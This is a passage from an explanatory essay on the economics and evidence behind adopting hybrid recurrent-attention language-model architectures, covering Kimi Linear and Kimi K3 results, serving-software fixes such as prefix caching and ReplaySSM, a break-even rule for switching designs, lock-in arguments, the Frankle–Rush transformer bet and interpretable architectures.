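| BIG-Bench Hard | 71.6 | 72.9 | 70.6 |
| MATH | 54.7 | 54.7 | 54.1 |
| EvalPlus (programming) | 59.5 | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| RULER | 81.3 | 84.3 | 80.5 |
| RepoQA | 63.0 | 68.5 | 63.0 |
| Frames | 60.5 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| LongBench V2 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 32.6 |
| Average of eight long-text tests | 52.2 | 54.5 | 51.2 |

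The KDA hybrid did not beat full attention on every task, although Zhang and colleagues claim a sizeable lead on all the tasks they evaluated. It tied on MATH and scored lower on Frames and LongBench V2. After fine-tuning, it also scored slightly lower on LiveBench, a broad test, and on EvalPlus. Frames tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents, the kind of task on which MiniMax's and NVIDIA's hybrids had shown weaknesses. The KDA hybrid trailed by only 1.7 points on Frames, too small a gap to confirm the same weakness, but the result doesn't rule it out.

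Kimi Linear's lead on long texts also depended on combining its recurrent KDA layers with attention layers that have no position encoding. The model leaves position to the recurrent layers, whose decay already makes recent tokens count more. Moonshot trained another version with a standard position encoding in the attention layers, and it averaged 51.8 on the long-text tests, slightly below full attention. The version without the encoding averaged 54.5.

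In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the accuracy of Moonshot's hybrid rose faster than the transformer's, both on the training problems and on two separate tests. Ai2's hybrid had fallen behind its transformer in competition mathematics after post-training. Moonshot's result suggests that this is not a general weakness of hybrids, although the two labs used different data and training methods.

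### A small saving in training and a larger one in serving

The saving in training compute was modest. Moonshot compared the two designs at five sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, and fitted a curve of loss against compute C, measured in petaflop/s-days. The Chinese translation of the paper, *Kimi 线性* (2025), gives these curves:

- full attention: L = 2.3092 C^(−0.0536)
- Kimi Linear: L = 2.2879 C^(−0.0527)

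The transformer reportedly needed about 16% more compute than the hybrid to reach the same loss. Moonshot had tuned the training settings for the transformer and reused them for the hybrid, so tuning them for the hybrid might increase that figure somewhat.

The hybrid's curve is flatter, as it was for MiniMax's first hybrid, so its advantage shrinks as compute grows. The formulas give a factor of 1.18 at the compute used for the smallest models, 1.14 for the largest and about 1.08 for the 48-billion-parameter runs. The curves cross at about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which a model with Kimi K3's active parameters would reach after roughly 4 trillion training tokens. The fit predicts no saving for a model like K3, but the exponents differ by only 0.0009 and a fit to five small models isn't that precise, so the factor at K3's size could be larger or smaller than 1.16.

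A savings factor of 1.16 would not normally raise MMLU-Pro by almost four points. Some of that gain may be luck, since Moonshot trained only one model of each kind at 48 billion parameters. Hybrids may also acquire knowledge faster than their average loss suggests. Olmo Hybrid similarly had a higher savings factor on MMLU than on loss.

The gain in serving speed was larger, but only on long prompts. For prompts of up to about 16,000 tokens, the hybrid was no faster than full attention. At a million tokens, it processed the prompt 2.9 times as fast and generated text 2.2 times as fast. *Kimi Linear* reports these figures for one text at a time. The widely quoted sixfold speedup (1.84 milliseconds per token against 11.48) depends on processing more texts together, which the hybrid can do because its KV cache is about a quarter of the size.

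### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active per token. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls it essentially a production version of Kimi Linear, scaled up from 48 billion parameters. It has 69 KDA layers and 24 latent attention layers. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, every fourth layer is an attention layer, with an extra one at the end.

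Moonshot changed the decay in K3 so that a channel keeps at least 0.67% of its contents at each token, whereas in Kimi Linear it could lose practically everything at a single token. This guaranteed minimum lets the software use faster matrix-multiplication units.

At two bytes per number, K3's recurrent layers use about 222 MiB of memory for each text, whatever its length, and its attention layers add 27 KiB per token. By codepointer's calculation, the same model with latent attention in all 93 layers would need 105 KiB per token. K3 therefore uses more memory than that alternative on texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, and less on longer ones. At a million tokens, K3 needs about 27 GiB and the alternative would need about 105 GiB.

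Latent attention saves far more memory than the recurrent layers do. Ordinary attention with separate keys and values for all 96 heads would take about 43 times as much memory per layer as latent attention, while the recurrent layers reduce the total by at most a factor of 3.9. A model can save a great deal of memory without recurrent layers. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has none and stores 890 bytes per token, about a thirtieth of K3's figure, although it is smaller and stores its main cache entries in about four bits per number.

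Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 improved "overall scaling efficiency" by about 2.5 times over Kimi K2. Moonshot attributes the gain only partly to KDA. It also credits a sparser mixture of experts, better training methods and data, and attention residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier ones. If the hybrid contributed a factor of 1.16 and the gains multiply, the other changes together contributed a factor of about 2.2.

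K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests. According to codepointer, Claude Fable 5 had 59.9, GPT-5.6 Sol had 58.9, and the next open-weight model, GLM-5.2, had 51.1. K3 is strong evidence that a hybrid can work at the largest scale. No matched transformer of that size exists, so we can't tell from its scores how much the recurrent layers helped or hurt.

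Moonshot trained K3 for long agent tasks and warns that its output can become very unstable if software removes earlier reasoning from the conversation. The conversation therefore keeps growing as the model works. Scholak had predicted after MiniMax's reversal that this kind of use would eventually make hybrids essential.

### Reusing a recurrent state

MiniMax's Sun had named three practical obstacles to efficient attention: prefix caching, speculative decoding and rounding errors in the recurrent state. Engineers found working solutions to all three within about a year.

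Prefix caching was the hardest problem for K3. To reuse its work on a shared prompt, the server needs saved copies of the recurrent state, and each copy takes as much memory as K3's attention cache for about 8,400 tokens. Saving a copy every 128 tokens of a 100,000-token prompt would take 169 GiB, while the attention cache for the whole prompt takes 2.6 GiB. Storing the state as 32-bit numbers, as vLLM does, nearly doubles the memory for each copy.

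The vLLM serving program had therefore stored states in large blocks and could reuse one only if a whole block matched, so two requests could share almost their entire prompt and still miss the cache. Moonshot and vLLM's developers fixed this together by separating the size of a storage block from the points where two texts can match (vLLM, 2026). vLLM can now save a valid state partway through a block. When a later request matches that state, vLLM copies it and continues from the copy, leaving the shared version unchanged.

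LMSYS (2026), the group behind the rival serving program SGLang, describes a related method. SGLang saves a snapshot after each chunk of the prompt, when generation begins and when the request ends. It keeps the snapshots in a shared store and can delete them when it needs space, so each running request needs reserved room for as few as four states of its own.

Moonshot reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work on its own service comes from the cache. It charges $0.30 per million tokens for cached input and $3.00 for uncached input. The company could hardly afford that discount if it had to process most of the cached text again.

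Moonshot, NVIDIA, AMD and vLLM's developers all had to do work to get this far, both on KDA and on the model's other new components. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July but waited until 27 July to release the weights, partly to give the open-source developers time to finish. This is a good example of the work needed to switch architectures, but part of it only had to be done once, since the new caching code in vLLM also serves other hybrids.

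### ReplaySSM

The other two obstacles, speculative decoding and rounding, come from the way serving software updates the state. For each token, the software normally reads the whole state from the GPU's main memory, changes it and writes it back. Each of the 40 recurrent layers in Nemotron 3 Super has a fixed-size state of 4 MiB per text. With 256 texts in progress, the GPU reads and writes a total of 80 GiB to add one token to each. Liou and colleagues, who include Mamba's co-creator Tri Dao, found that these updates took longer than attention until the texts reached about 100,000 tokens.

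ReplaySSM, which they published in October 2026, avoids most of the writing. It keeps an older copy of the state, S₀, and a short list of the keys, values and decay rates that have arrived since. For Mamba-2, the current state is

S = γ₀S₀ + Σⱼ γⱼvⱼkⱼᵀ,

where j runs over the tokens in the list and each γ is the product of all later decay rates. The layer can compute its output from S₀ and the list without storing S. After 16 tokens, the software folds the list into S₀ and starts a new one. This takes 16 reads and one write of the full state, compared with 16 reads and 16 writes before, so memory traffic falls by almost half. Gated DeltaNet works the same way, with corrected values in the list.

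The list also makes speculative decoding easier. When the main model rejects part of a draft, the software drops the rejected tokens from the list. Previously, vLLM had to save a full copy of the state for every draft token, which slowed generation and limited how many texts a GPU could handle.

ReplaySSM can keep two versions of S₀. The layer computes most outputs from a low-precision version, which is faster to read. It updates the state from a more precise version, so rounding errors in the low-precision one never carry over into later states.

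Liou and colleagues tested ReplaySSM on two Nemotron 3 models and two Qwen3.5 models. When generating 256 texts at once, the models ran 1.20 to 1.47 times as fast as with a tuned version of vLLM. With speculative decoding, the two larger models, each with about 120 billion parameters, reached about 1.8 times vLLM's throughput. The published software supports Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. These improvements came a year after Qwen3-Next, so Alibaba and NVIDIA had adopted hybrids when a good part of their advantage was still being lost to inefficient serving software.

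### Open-weight models in December 2026

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. According to Raschka, it keeps all 69 KDA layers but replaces the 24 latent-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. At a million tokens, the sparse-attention layers read about one in 500 earlier tokens. This saves computation and memory traffic but, as in DeepSeek's first version, doesn't shrink the cache.

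Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash combines KDA with sparse attention in the same way. Sparse attention and recurrence began as competing ways to reduce the computation that long texts require, but two leading developers now each use both in a single model.

| Model family | Recurrent layers | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.8 (Alibaba) | Yes | Full, in a minority of layers |
| Nemotron 3 (NVIDIA) | Yes | Full, in a minority of layers |
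| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Yes | Sparse, in a minority of layers |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Zhipu) | Yes | Sparse, in a minority of layers |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | No | Sparse |
| DeepSeek V4 and V4.1 | No | Compressed and sparse |
| MiniMax M3 and M4 | No | Sparse, with some full attention in M3 |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | No | Sliding windows, with some full attention |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | No | Local, with some full attention |

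Hybrids are common among the leading open families, but DeepSeek and MiniMax still build very large models without recurrence. None of the families in the table uses full attention in every layer, so hybrids are one of several alternatives that have replaced the plain transformer layout in these models.

The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a hybrid. Raschka calculated from Artificial Analysis scores that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. This gap isn't evidence for or against its architecture, because the closed laboratories also have different data, training methods and computing power.

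### What outsiders know about closed models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not disclose how their leading closed models mix tokens. Google's open Gemma 4 has no recurrent layers, but this is weak evidence about Gemini. Google serves Gemini on its own hardware and can support it with its own software, so the practical obstacles that slowed hybrids in open-source tools would matter less.

People outside the companies that make the leading closed models can only guess whether those models are hybrids. Benchmark scores can't settle it, since hybrids and transformers can reach similar results, and neither can long context windows, since DeepSeek handles a million tokens with attention alone. In March 2026, Nathan Lambert, who led Olmo Hybrid's post-training, called it a coin flip.

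## How much better a challenger had to be

Laboratories that publish their designs have drawn different conclusions from similar results. In 2026, Merrill and colleagues wrote that there was still no consensus on whether the advantages of hybrids justified the cost and risk of switching. By then Alibaba and NVIDIA had switched to hybrids, while MiniMax had tried one and returned to the transformer.

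The table compares the cases. A matched test is one where a single developer trained both designs on the same or nearly the same data.

| Design | Attention kept | Measured advantage | Largest matched test | What blocked or allowed adoption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | None | Loss about equal | 8B parameters, 3.5T tokens | Poor copying and retrieval | Used mainly inside hybrids |
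| RWKV-7 | None | Not measured | None at large scale | Little compute, patchy software support, limited recall | Few users |
| Griffin | Sliding windows in 1 layer of 3 | 1.6 points on six tests | 7B against 6B, 0.3T tokens | Sliding windows alone save most of the memory | Left out of the main Gemma models |
| Sparse attention | Every layer, reading selected tokens | Equal quality, less computation on long texts | 109B, 3T tokens (MiniMax) | Can be added to a trained transformer | Adopted by DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax |
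| MiniMax's lightning hybrid | 1 layer in 8 | Savings factor 1.8, falling to 1.45 | 28B, 1T tokens | Weak multi-hop reasoning, immature serving software | Dropped after M1 |
| Olmo Hybrid | 1 layer in 4 | Savings factor about 1.5 | 7B, 6T tokens | Slow serving software | Research model, followed by Olmicro |
| NVIDIA's Mamba-2 hybrid | 4 layers of 28 | 2.6 points on twelve tests | 8B, 3.5T tokens | A few attention layers restored recall | Developed into Nemotron |
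| Kimi Linear | 7 layers of 27 | Savings factor 1.16 | 48B, 1.4T tokens | Long agent tasks, new caching software | Scaled up to Kimi K3 |

No single savings factor separates the designs laboratories adopted from those they dropped. MiniMax abandoned the hybrid with the highest factor, and Moonshot scaled up the one with the lowest. The figures are not strictly comparable, because each developer fitted its own curves at its own loss levels and MiniMax's fit was rougher than Moonshot's. Better measurements might bring the two factors closer together, but they would not explain why the two companies decided differently. To explain that, we also need to know what switching requires and how likely the new design is to fail.

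### A break-even rule

The following rule is only an illustration, and no laboratory has said it decides this way. Let C be the cost of training a model with the old design, F the fixed cost of switching, and s the savings factor. Let p be the probability that the new run fails and the laboratory must retrain the model with the old design.

Staying with the old design costs C. Switching costs C/s for the new run, F for the preparation, and on average pC for repeated runs. Switching therefore pays if

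C/s + F + pC < C, or 1/s < 1 − p − F/C.

| Probability of failure | Savings factor needed if F is 5% of C | Savings factor needed if F is 25% of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 0.2 | 1.33 | 1.82 |
| 0.4 | 1.82 | 2.86 |
| 0.6 | 2.86 | 6.67 |

The required savings factor rises faster and faster as the risk increases. If p and F/C add up to 1 or more, no savings factor is high enough.

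If F is 5% of the budget, Moonshot's factor of 1.16 would justify a switch only if the chance of failure were below 9%. The limit would be 26% for MiniMax's 1.45 and 28% for Ai2's 1.5. Failure here includes a run that goes smoothly but produces a model that is worse at something users need. MiniMax says its hybrid failed this way. The savings factor could not have predicted that, because it measures only average loss.

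The fixed cost matters much more to a small laboratory. New software that takes 5% of a large budget takes 50% of a budget a tenth the size, which raises the required factor from 1.33 to 3.33 when p is 0.2. But much of this software is public, so the next laboratory to build a hybrid can reuse it.

The rule also assumes that a laboratory discovers a failure only at the end of the run. If it can tell after a quarter of the run, the condition becomes

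(1 − 0.75p)/s < 1 − p − F/C.

With p at 0.4 and F at 5%, the required factor falls from 1.82 to 1.27, which makes trial models valuable. Kimi K3 has about 35 times as many active parameters as Kimi Linear, so each training token takes roughly 35 times as much computation. Moonshot could find most of the problems with its recurrent layers before committing to a run that large. A trial helps less when a weakness appears only in larger models or on tasks that are hard to measure, and MiniMax reported both problems.

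### Savings after training

A lab trains a model once and may then serve it to millions of people, so lower serving costs can justify switching to a new design even if it needs as much training compute as the old one.

If s = 1, p = 0.2 and F is 5% of C, the laboratory expects to lose a quarter of its training budget on preparation and repeated runs. The new design has an 80% chance of working, and the laboratory gets the serving savings only if it does, so those savings have to exceed 0.25/0.8, or about 31%, of the training budget. If the laboratory spends twice as much on serving as on training, a 16% reduction in serving costs is enough.

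This helps explain the adoption of sparse attention. DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax reported that it roughly matched full attention in quality and saved nothing in ordinary pretraining, but saved a lot on long texts. The explanation also fits Kimi K3, which Moonshot built for long agent tasks. Kimi Linear was no faster than full attention on prompts of up to about 16,000 tokens, so a company whose users mostly send short prompts would have had little reason to switch.

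The saving has to be measured against the best version of attention the laboratory could use instead. Griffin had a real advantage over a transformer with full attention, but by the time of Gemma 3, Google had an easier way to get most of it. Gemma 3's sliding windows had already removed most of the KV cache, so recurrent layers could have saved little more. Each improvement to attention therefore raises the advantage over full attention that a challenger needs.

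Serving speed also matters during reinforcement learning, because the model generates large numbers of answers as it trains. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report that their converted 32-billion-parameter hybrid produced correct answers to competition problems up to 1.6 times as fast as the equivalent transformer. At first, Ai2's serving software made its hybrid slower than Olmo 3.

### Changes that laboratories did adopt

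Labs have changed other parts of their models many times. The table gives the approximate gain in training efficiency from each change and the time from publication to use in a major model.

| Change | Savings factor | Introduced | Early major use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer instead of LSTM | 7 to 77 | 2017 | GPT and BERT, 2018 | 1 year |
| Mixture of experts | Up to 2 | 2017 | Mixtral, 2023 | Over 6 years |
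| Muon optimiser | About 2 | Late 2024 | Kimi K2, 2025 | Under 1 year |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.44 | 2021 | PaLM, 2022 | 1 year |
| SwiGLU activation | 1.17 | 2020 | PaLM, 2022 | 2 years |
| Gated DeltaNet in a hybrid | About 1.5 | Late 2024 | Qwen3-Next, 2025 | Under 1 year |

Estimates of the transformer's advantage over other designs vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of published models, puts it at a factor of about 7, equivalent to nearly two years of progress in the field. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, cites a factor of 60 from the same research. According to the 2024 study, the result depends on how one evaluates the transformer.

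Gundlach and colleagues trained their own transformers and LSTMs and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. They subtracted the loss of 1.9 that they assumed would remain with unlimited compute, and fitted the rest with these curves:

- LSTM: 39.7 C^(−0.067)
- modern transformer: 86.2 C^(−0.093)

By these curves, an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ operations uses about 7 times as much compute as a transformer that reaches the same loss. At 10²⁰ operations, it uses about 90 times as much. The factor nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at 77 for 2017 compute budgets and, for an early transformer recipe, at 352 for 2023 budgets.

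The larger figures are extrapolations from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and small changes in the exponents alter them greatly. But even a factor of 7 would justify a switch with an 80% chance of failure, if F is 5% of C. The early transformers were also small enough to train in days, so a failed attempt took little time or compute.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a likely reason for the growing gap. LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a text about as well as transformers did, but their predictions soon stopped improving as the text went on, while those of transformers continued to improve. Modern recurrent layers make much better use of long texts, though their difficulty with recall is a milder form of the same weakness.

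No challenger since then has shown an advantage that grows like this. The hybrid's advantage shrank with compute in MiniMax's and Moonshot's fits. It grew in Ai2's, but with wide uncertainty.

Mixture of experts and Muon are more useful comparisons because their gains are closer to those of hybrids. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from published comparisons that mixture of experts saves at most a factor of 2. The modern version appeared in 2017, and Google trained very large models with it in 2021. It became common in open-weight models only after Mistral AI released Mixtral in December 2023, although closed laboratories may have used it earlier. These models have to divide tokens evenly among their experts and move the tokens between GPUs, and all their parameters take up memory even when most are idle. Laboratories needed new training and serving software to handle this.

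Muon is an optimiser that evens out each update to a weight matrix, so that the change isn't concentrated in a few dominant directions. In early 2025 Moonshot estimated that Muon needed about half the training compute of AdamW, the usual choice. A few months later Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. The gain was about the same as for mixture of experts, but adoption took months instead of years. Changing the optimiser affects only training, so the finished model runs on the same serving software. Moonshot still had to add a safeguard against attention scores that grew too large.

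SwiGLU, a replacement for the activation function in the feed-forward network, shows that a small gain can be enough. Gundlach and colleagues measured a factor of 1.17 for it, almost the same as Moonshot's figure for Kimi Linear. Engineers can add SwiGLU in a few lines of code, so F and p are close to zero, and it became standard. Gundlach and colleagues measured an even smaller gain of 1.09 for RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation that is also widely used.

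Multiplying the individual gains from such changes does not reliably estimate their combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four post-2017 changes in one transformer, which should have raised the required compute by a factor of 3.55 if the separate gains multiplied. The measured factor was 1.33 from the fitted curves, or 2.7 from individual training runs. A hybrid's measured gain may likewise shrink when a laboratory combines the hybrid design with many other improvements.

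Alibaba adopted Gated DeltaNet surprisingly quickly, releasing Qwen3-Next nine months after the paper appeared in December 2024. A hybrid reached the size of Kimi K3 about two years and seven months after Mamba's publication in December 2023. That is much quicker than mixture of experts, even though hybrids also needed new serving software.

### Lock-in or real inferiority

Economists use the term lock-in for a standard that survives largely because everyone already uses it. The classic example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Paul David described in a 1985 essay. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. In 1989 Brian Arthur described the general process, in which each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next user, and early accidents can decide which technology wins.

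Suppose a transformer is worth 10 to a laboratory, plus 1 for every other laboratory that uses it and contributes software and know-how. A challenger is worth 12, plus 1 for every other user. If five laboratories already use the transformer, a sixth would get 15 from the transformer and 12 from the challenger. It chooses the transformer, which raises the transformer's value to a seventh laboratory to 16. Once the seventh has joined, all seven would get 18 instead of 16 if they moved to the challenger together, but a laboratory that moved alone would get only 12.

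*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) connects Arthur's argument to the AI researcher Sara Hooker's hardware and software lotteries, in which an idea can win partly because it is easy to run on the hardware and software of its time. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies this to the transformer, whose attention and feed-forward layers consist mostly of the large, regular matrix operations that GPUs do best. A design that trains efficiently attracts better tools and more investment, which improve it further. The paper adds that none of this proves the alternatives were better.

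Money and habit can have the same effect. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) names sunk costs and organisational routines among the causes of lock-in. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects the current paradigm to keep most research investment, because it already has the expertise and capital. Research on an unproven alternative is riskier and takes longer to pay off, and a switch could make existing assets worthless. That last risk is smaller for hybrids than for a completely new kind of AI, because a hybrid uses the same GPUs, data and feed-forward layers as a transformer.

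Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the QWERTY story in 1990. They found little reliable evidence that the rival Dvorak keyboard was much faster, and Dvorak himself had been involved in some of the favourable tests. They also argued that somebody can usually profit by organising a switch to a better technology if the switch would save more than it costs. A laboratory that keeps the transformer may simply have applied the break-even rule correctly.

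Machine-learning researchers have reason to doubt reports of better designs. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of published changes to the transformer in a single codebase. Most brought no meaningful improvement, and several of those that helped were minor changes or used more computation. In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures and found that the best design at one size was often not the best at another. The ordinary transformer scaled best overall.

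Lock-in and real inferiority lead to different predictions about the cases.

| Question | If lock-in is the cause | If inferiority is the cause | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do pure recurrent models do in matched tests? | As well as transformers | Worse at something important | About equal on average, much worse at recall |
| What do companies with their own hardware and software do? | Switch sooner than others | Keep attention | Google built Griffin but kept attention in Gemma |
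| Where do alternatives succeed? | Where transformers are not yet established | Where their weakness matters little | DNA, speech and small devices, mostly in hybrid form |
| How fast do good hybrids spread? | Slowly, after the software is ready | Quickly, once quality is high enough | Within about two years, before the software was ready |

Inferiority better explains why the pure designs didn't replace the transformer. Mamba-2 had a fair test at 8 billion parameters, run partly by its own creators, and it failed at copying from a list. Neither they nor the people behind Gated DeltaNet had a motive to protect the transformer. *Gated Delta Networks* introduced two hybrids alongside the pure layer, on the grounds that a fixed-size state makes retrieval hard.

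The third row fits both explanations. DNA models process very long inputs and speech models need quick responses, and both requirements favour a fixed-size memory. Both fields also had less transformer software to replace. RWKV is also hard to classify because it never had a matched test at large scale, so neither lock-in nor inferiority can fully explain why it has so few users.

Hybrids were adopted so quickly that strong lock-in seems unlikely. Alibaba and NVIDIA put them into their main model families while serving software still wasted much of the benefit. But the difficulty of switching did contribute to MiniMax's return to full attention, and MiniMax's next efficient design kept an ordinary cache.

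Hardware has also influenced the challengers. Mamba-2's shared decay rate and the limit on decay in Kimi K3 both exist because GPUs are fastest at matrix multiplication, and the delta rule got little attention until it had an efficient GPU algorithm. Designs that might have worked well on other hardware may never have reached a matched test, and we can't tell from the cases here how many there were.

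Lock-in may also make a challenger's measured savings factor too low, because fewer people have worked on the challenger. Researchers spent years learning how to tune and scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might have done better with the same effort. Moonshot measured its hybrid using training settings tuned for the transformer.

Small tests can also mislead because a design's efficiency relative to the transformer may change with size. In the fit by Merrill and colleagues, a pure Gated DeltaNet model has a savings factor in training tokens of 0.82 at a billion parameters, which means it needs more tokens than the transformer. At 70 billion, the projected factor is about 1.7. This projection goes far beyond the data, but if it were right, a laboratory that tested the design only at a billion parameters would reject it for an inefficiency that disappears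 at larger sizes. The laboratory would also need to test recall separately, because average loss can hide poor recall at any size.

### Converting a trained transformer

A laboratory can reduce the risk by converting a transformer it has already trained. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say the knowledge in existing models is, in practice, "locked to their architecture", and they developed their Priming method to move it to a new one.

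The method first estimates which attention layers the model can best do without. It replaces them with recurrent layers, which it initializes with the query, key and value matrices of the attention layers, since both kinds of layer use these three vectors. The feed-forward networks and the remaining attention layers keep their weights. The new layers learn to imitate the ones they replaced, and then the whole model trains on next-token prediction.

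Alibaba had trained Qwen3-8B on 36 trillion tokens, and the conversion used fewer than 150 billion, or about 0.4% of that. The converted 32-billion-parameter hybrid scored 3.8 points higher than the original Qwen3-32B on reasoning tests. When the original transformer received the same additional training, it did about 1% better than the hybrid, so most of the gain came from the training rather than the architecture.

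Conversion in effect reduces p, because a failure wastes less than 1% of the training budget and the laboratory still has a working transformer. It also reduces F, since the original model can use an established training recipe, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues still had to write new code for training on long texts and a plugin for vLLM. A laboratory that converts has already paid the full cost of training a transformer, so it can't benefit from a hybrid's savings factor. It has to recover the cost of conversion through lower serving costs.

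Because each conversion needs so little compute, researchers can also try more designs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues converted the same model with three recurrent layers. Gated KalmaNet, which solves a small regression problem at each token, did best on long reasoning tasks, followed by Gated DeltaNet and then Mamba-2. All three beat sliding windows by at least 5.5% on long-text tests, even when the windows used two to four times as much memory. In Zhipu's conversions, well-placed sliding windows did better on one test and Gated DeltaNet did better on the other. Rankings from conversions may differ from rankings of models trained from scratch, since the new layers have to fit into a network that learned to work with attention.

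*Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues at Apple, 2026) converted the transformer Pythia-1B into a modified Mamba without keeping any attention. Direct conversion lost too much quality, so the researchers first trained a linear-attention model to imitate Pythia-1B, then used it to initialise and train the modified Mamba. With 10 billion tokens of training, the result reached a perplexity of 14.01, compared with 13.86 for the original, a difference in loss of only about 0.01.

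The converted model still fell short on tasks that depend on recalling information from the prompt. Conversion removes most of the cost of training a new kind of model, but it doesn't remove the weakness of a fixed-size memory. This is further evidence that the challengers trailed because they were inferior to the transformer rather than because the field was locked in to it.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

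In 2022 the researcher Jonathan Frankle publicly bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Rush had become interested in S4, the state-space layer from which Mamba later developed.

Rush did not expect to win the bet. On Stanford's CS224U podcast, in *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush* (2022), he said that very large training runs force people to be conservative, because they have to plan years ahead and assemble the computing power and systems in advance. He also expected companies to build hardware for the transformer, which would leave even less room for alternatives. He said the bet was about the sociology of science as well as language processing, and that he had taken his side out of optimism that someone with a small budget could find something radically new.

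Part of that optimism was justified. Albert Gu, whom Rush named as an example, later co-created Mamba, and several companies have since used recurrent layers in very large models. Rush also worked on making it easier to switch. He co-authored *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), which presented an earlier method for converting transformers into hybrids.

Forecasters have mostly favoured Frankle. On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 19 forecasters answering nearly the same question put the probability that he is right at 98%. Traders on Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market on the bet itself, have given his side a 64% chance. Some of the difference may come from doubt about what counts as a transformer. One trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, but the discussion left the question open. Another reported that Rush would count a mixture of experts as a transformer if the experts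 were transformers, but this does not establish whether hybrids count.

Whether a model counts as a transformer depends on the definition. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention layers to do most of the mixing between tokens, but it counts linear attention as attention. The table compares that rule with two others.

| Definition of a transformer | Gemma 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nemotron 3 Super | RWKV-7 |
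|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has some softmax attention | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Most mixing layers use softmax attention | Yes | No | No | No |
| Most mixing layers use attention, including linear attention | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |

The last two entries are arguable because Mamba-2 and RWKV-7 use almost the same kind of update as linear attention. If linear attention counts as attention, nearly every design in the comparison could count as a transformer, so Rush could hardly have won with any of them.

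With less than a month left in the bet, no pure recurrent model is close to leading most benchmarks. If the best closed models use attention throughout, Frankle wins under any of these definitions. If they are hybrids, he and his opponent will have to agree on what "Transformer-like" means. They may not be able to find out which, because the companies don't disclose their models' designs.

Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes a bolder prediction from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that researchers will find another architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. A gain that large would satisfy the break-even rule even if the first attempt would probably fail, but none of the designs in these cases has come close to it.

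## Interpretable architectures judged by the same conditions

A laboratory that adopts an architecture built to be interpretable takes much the same risk as one that adopts a hybrid, but usually with no gain in efficiency. The penalty so far has ranged from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in computation, depending largely on how much of the model becomes interpretable.

In 2022 Anthropic made one of the smallest changes, replacing the activation function in the feed-forward network with the softmax linear unit. Neurons in an ordinary transformer often respond to several unrelated things, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. The softmax linear unit multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight among all the neurons in the layer, which favours the largest inputs. With inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the outputs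 are about 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so the ratio of the largest to the others rises from 4 to about 80.

People could interpret more of the neurons in the modified models, and performance hardly changed. But Anthropic had to add a normalisation step to keep performance up. That step can enlarge small values again, so the less readable features may have moved into those small values. Like SwiGLU, the change takes a few lines of code and carries little risk, but it leaves most of the computation as hard to follow as before.

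### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed far more in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections, which a person could follow.

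To measure the effect, the team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. They defined a circuit as a set of neurons and channels with their connections. For each task, a pruning procedure searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average value. At the same pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one. Disabling only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, which showed that the model depended on it.

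A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the researchers also chose three that looked simple and worked through them by hand, spending about a day on each. The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

The bracket-counting circuit was a better test because it led to a prediction. The model determines how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. A very long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list wrongly, and it did. Long lists also caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

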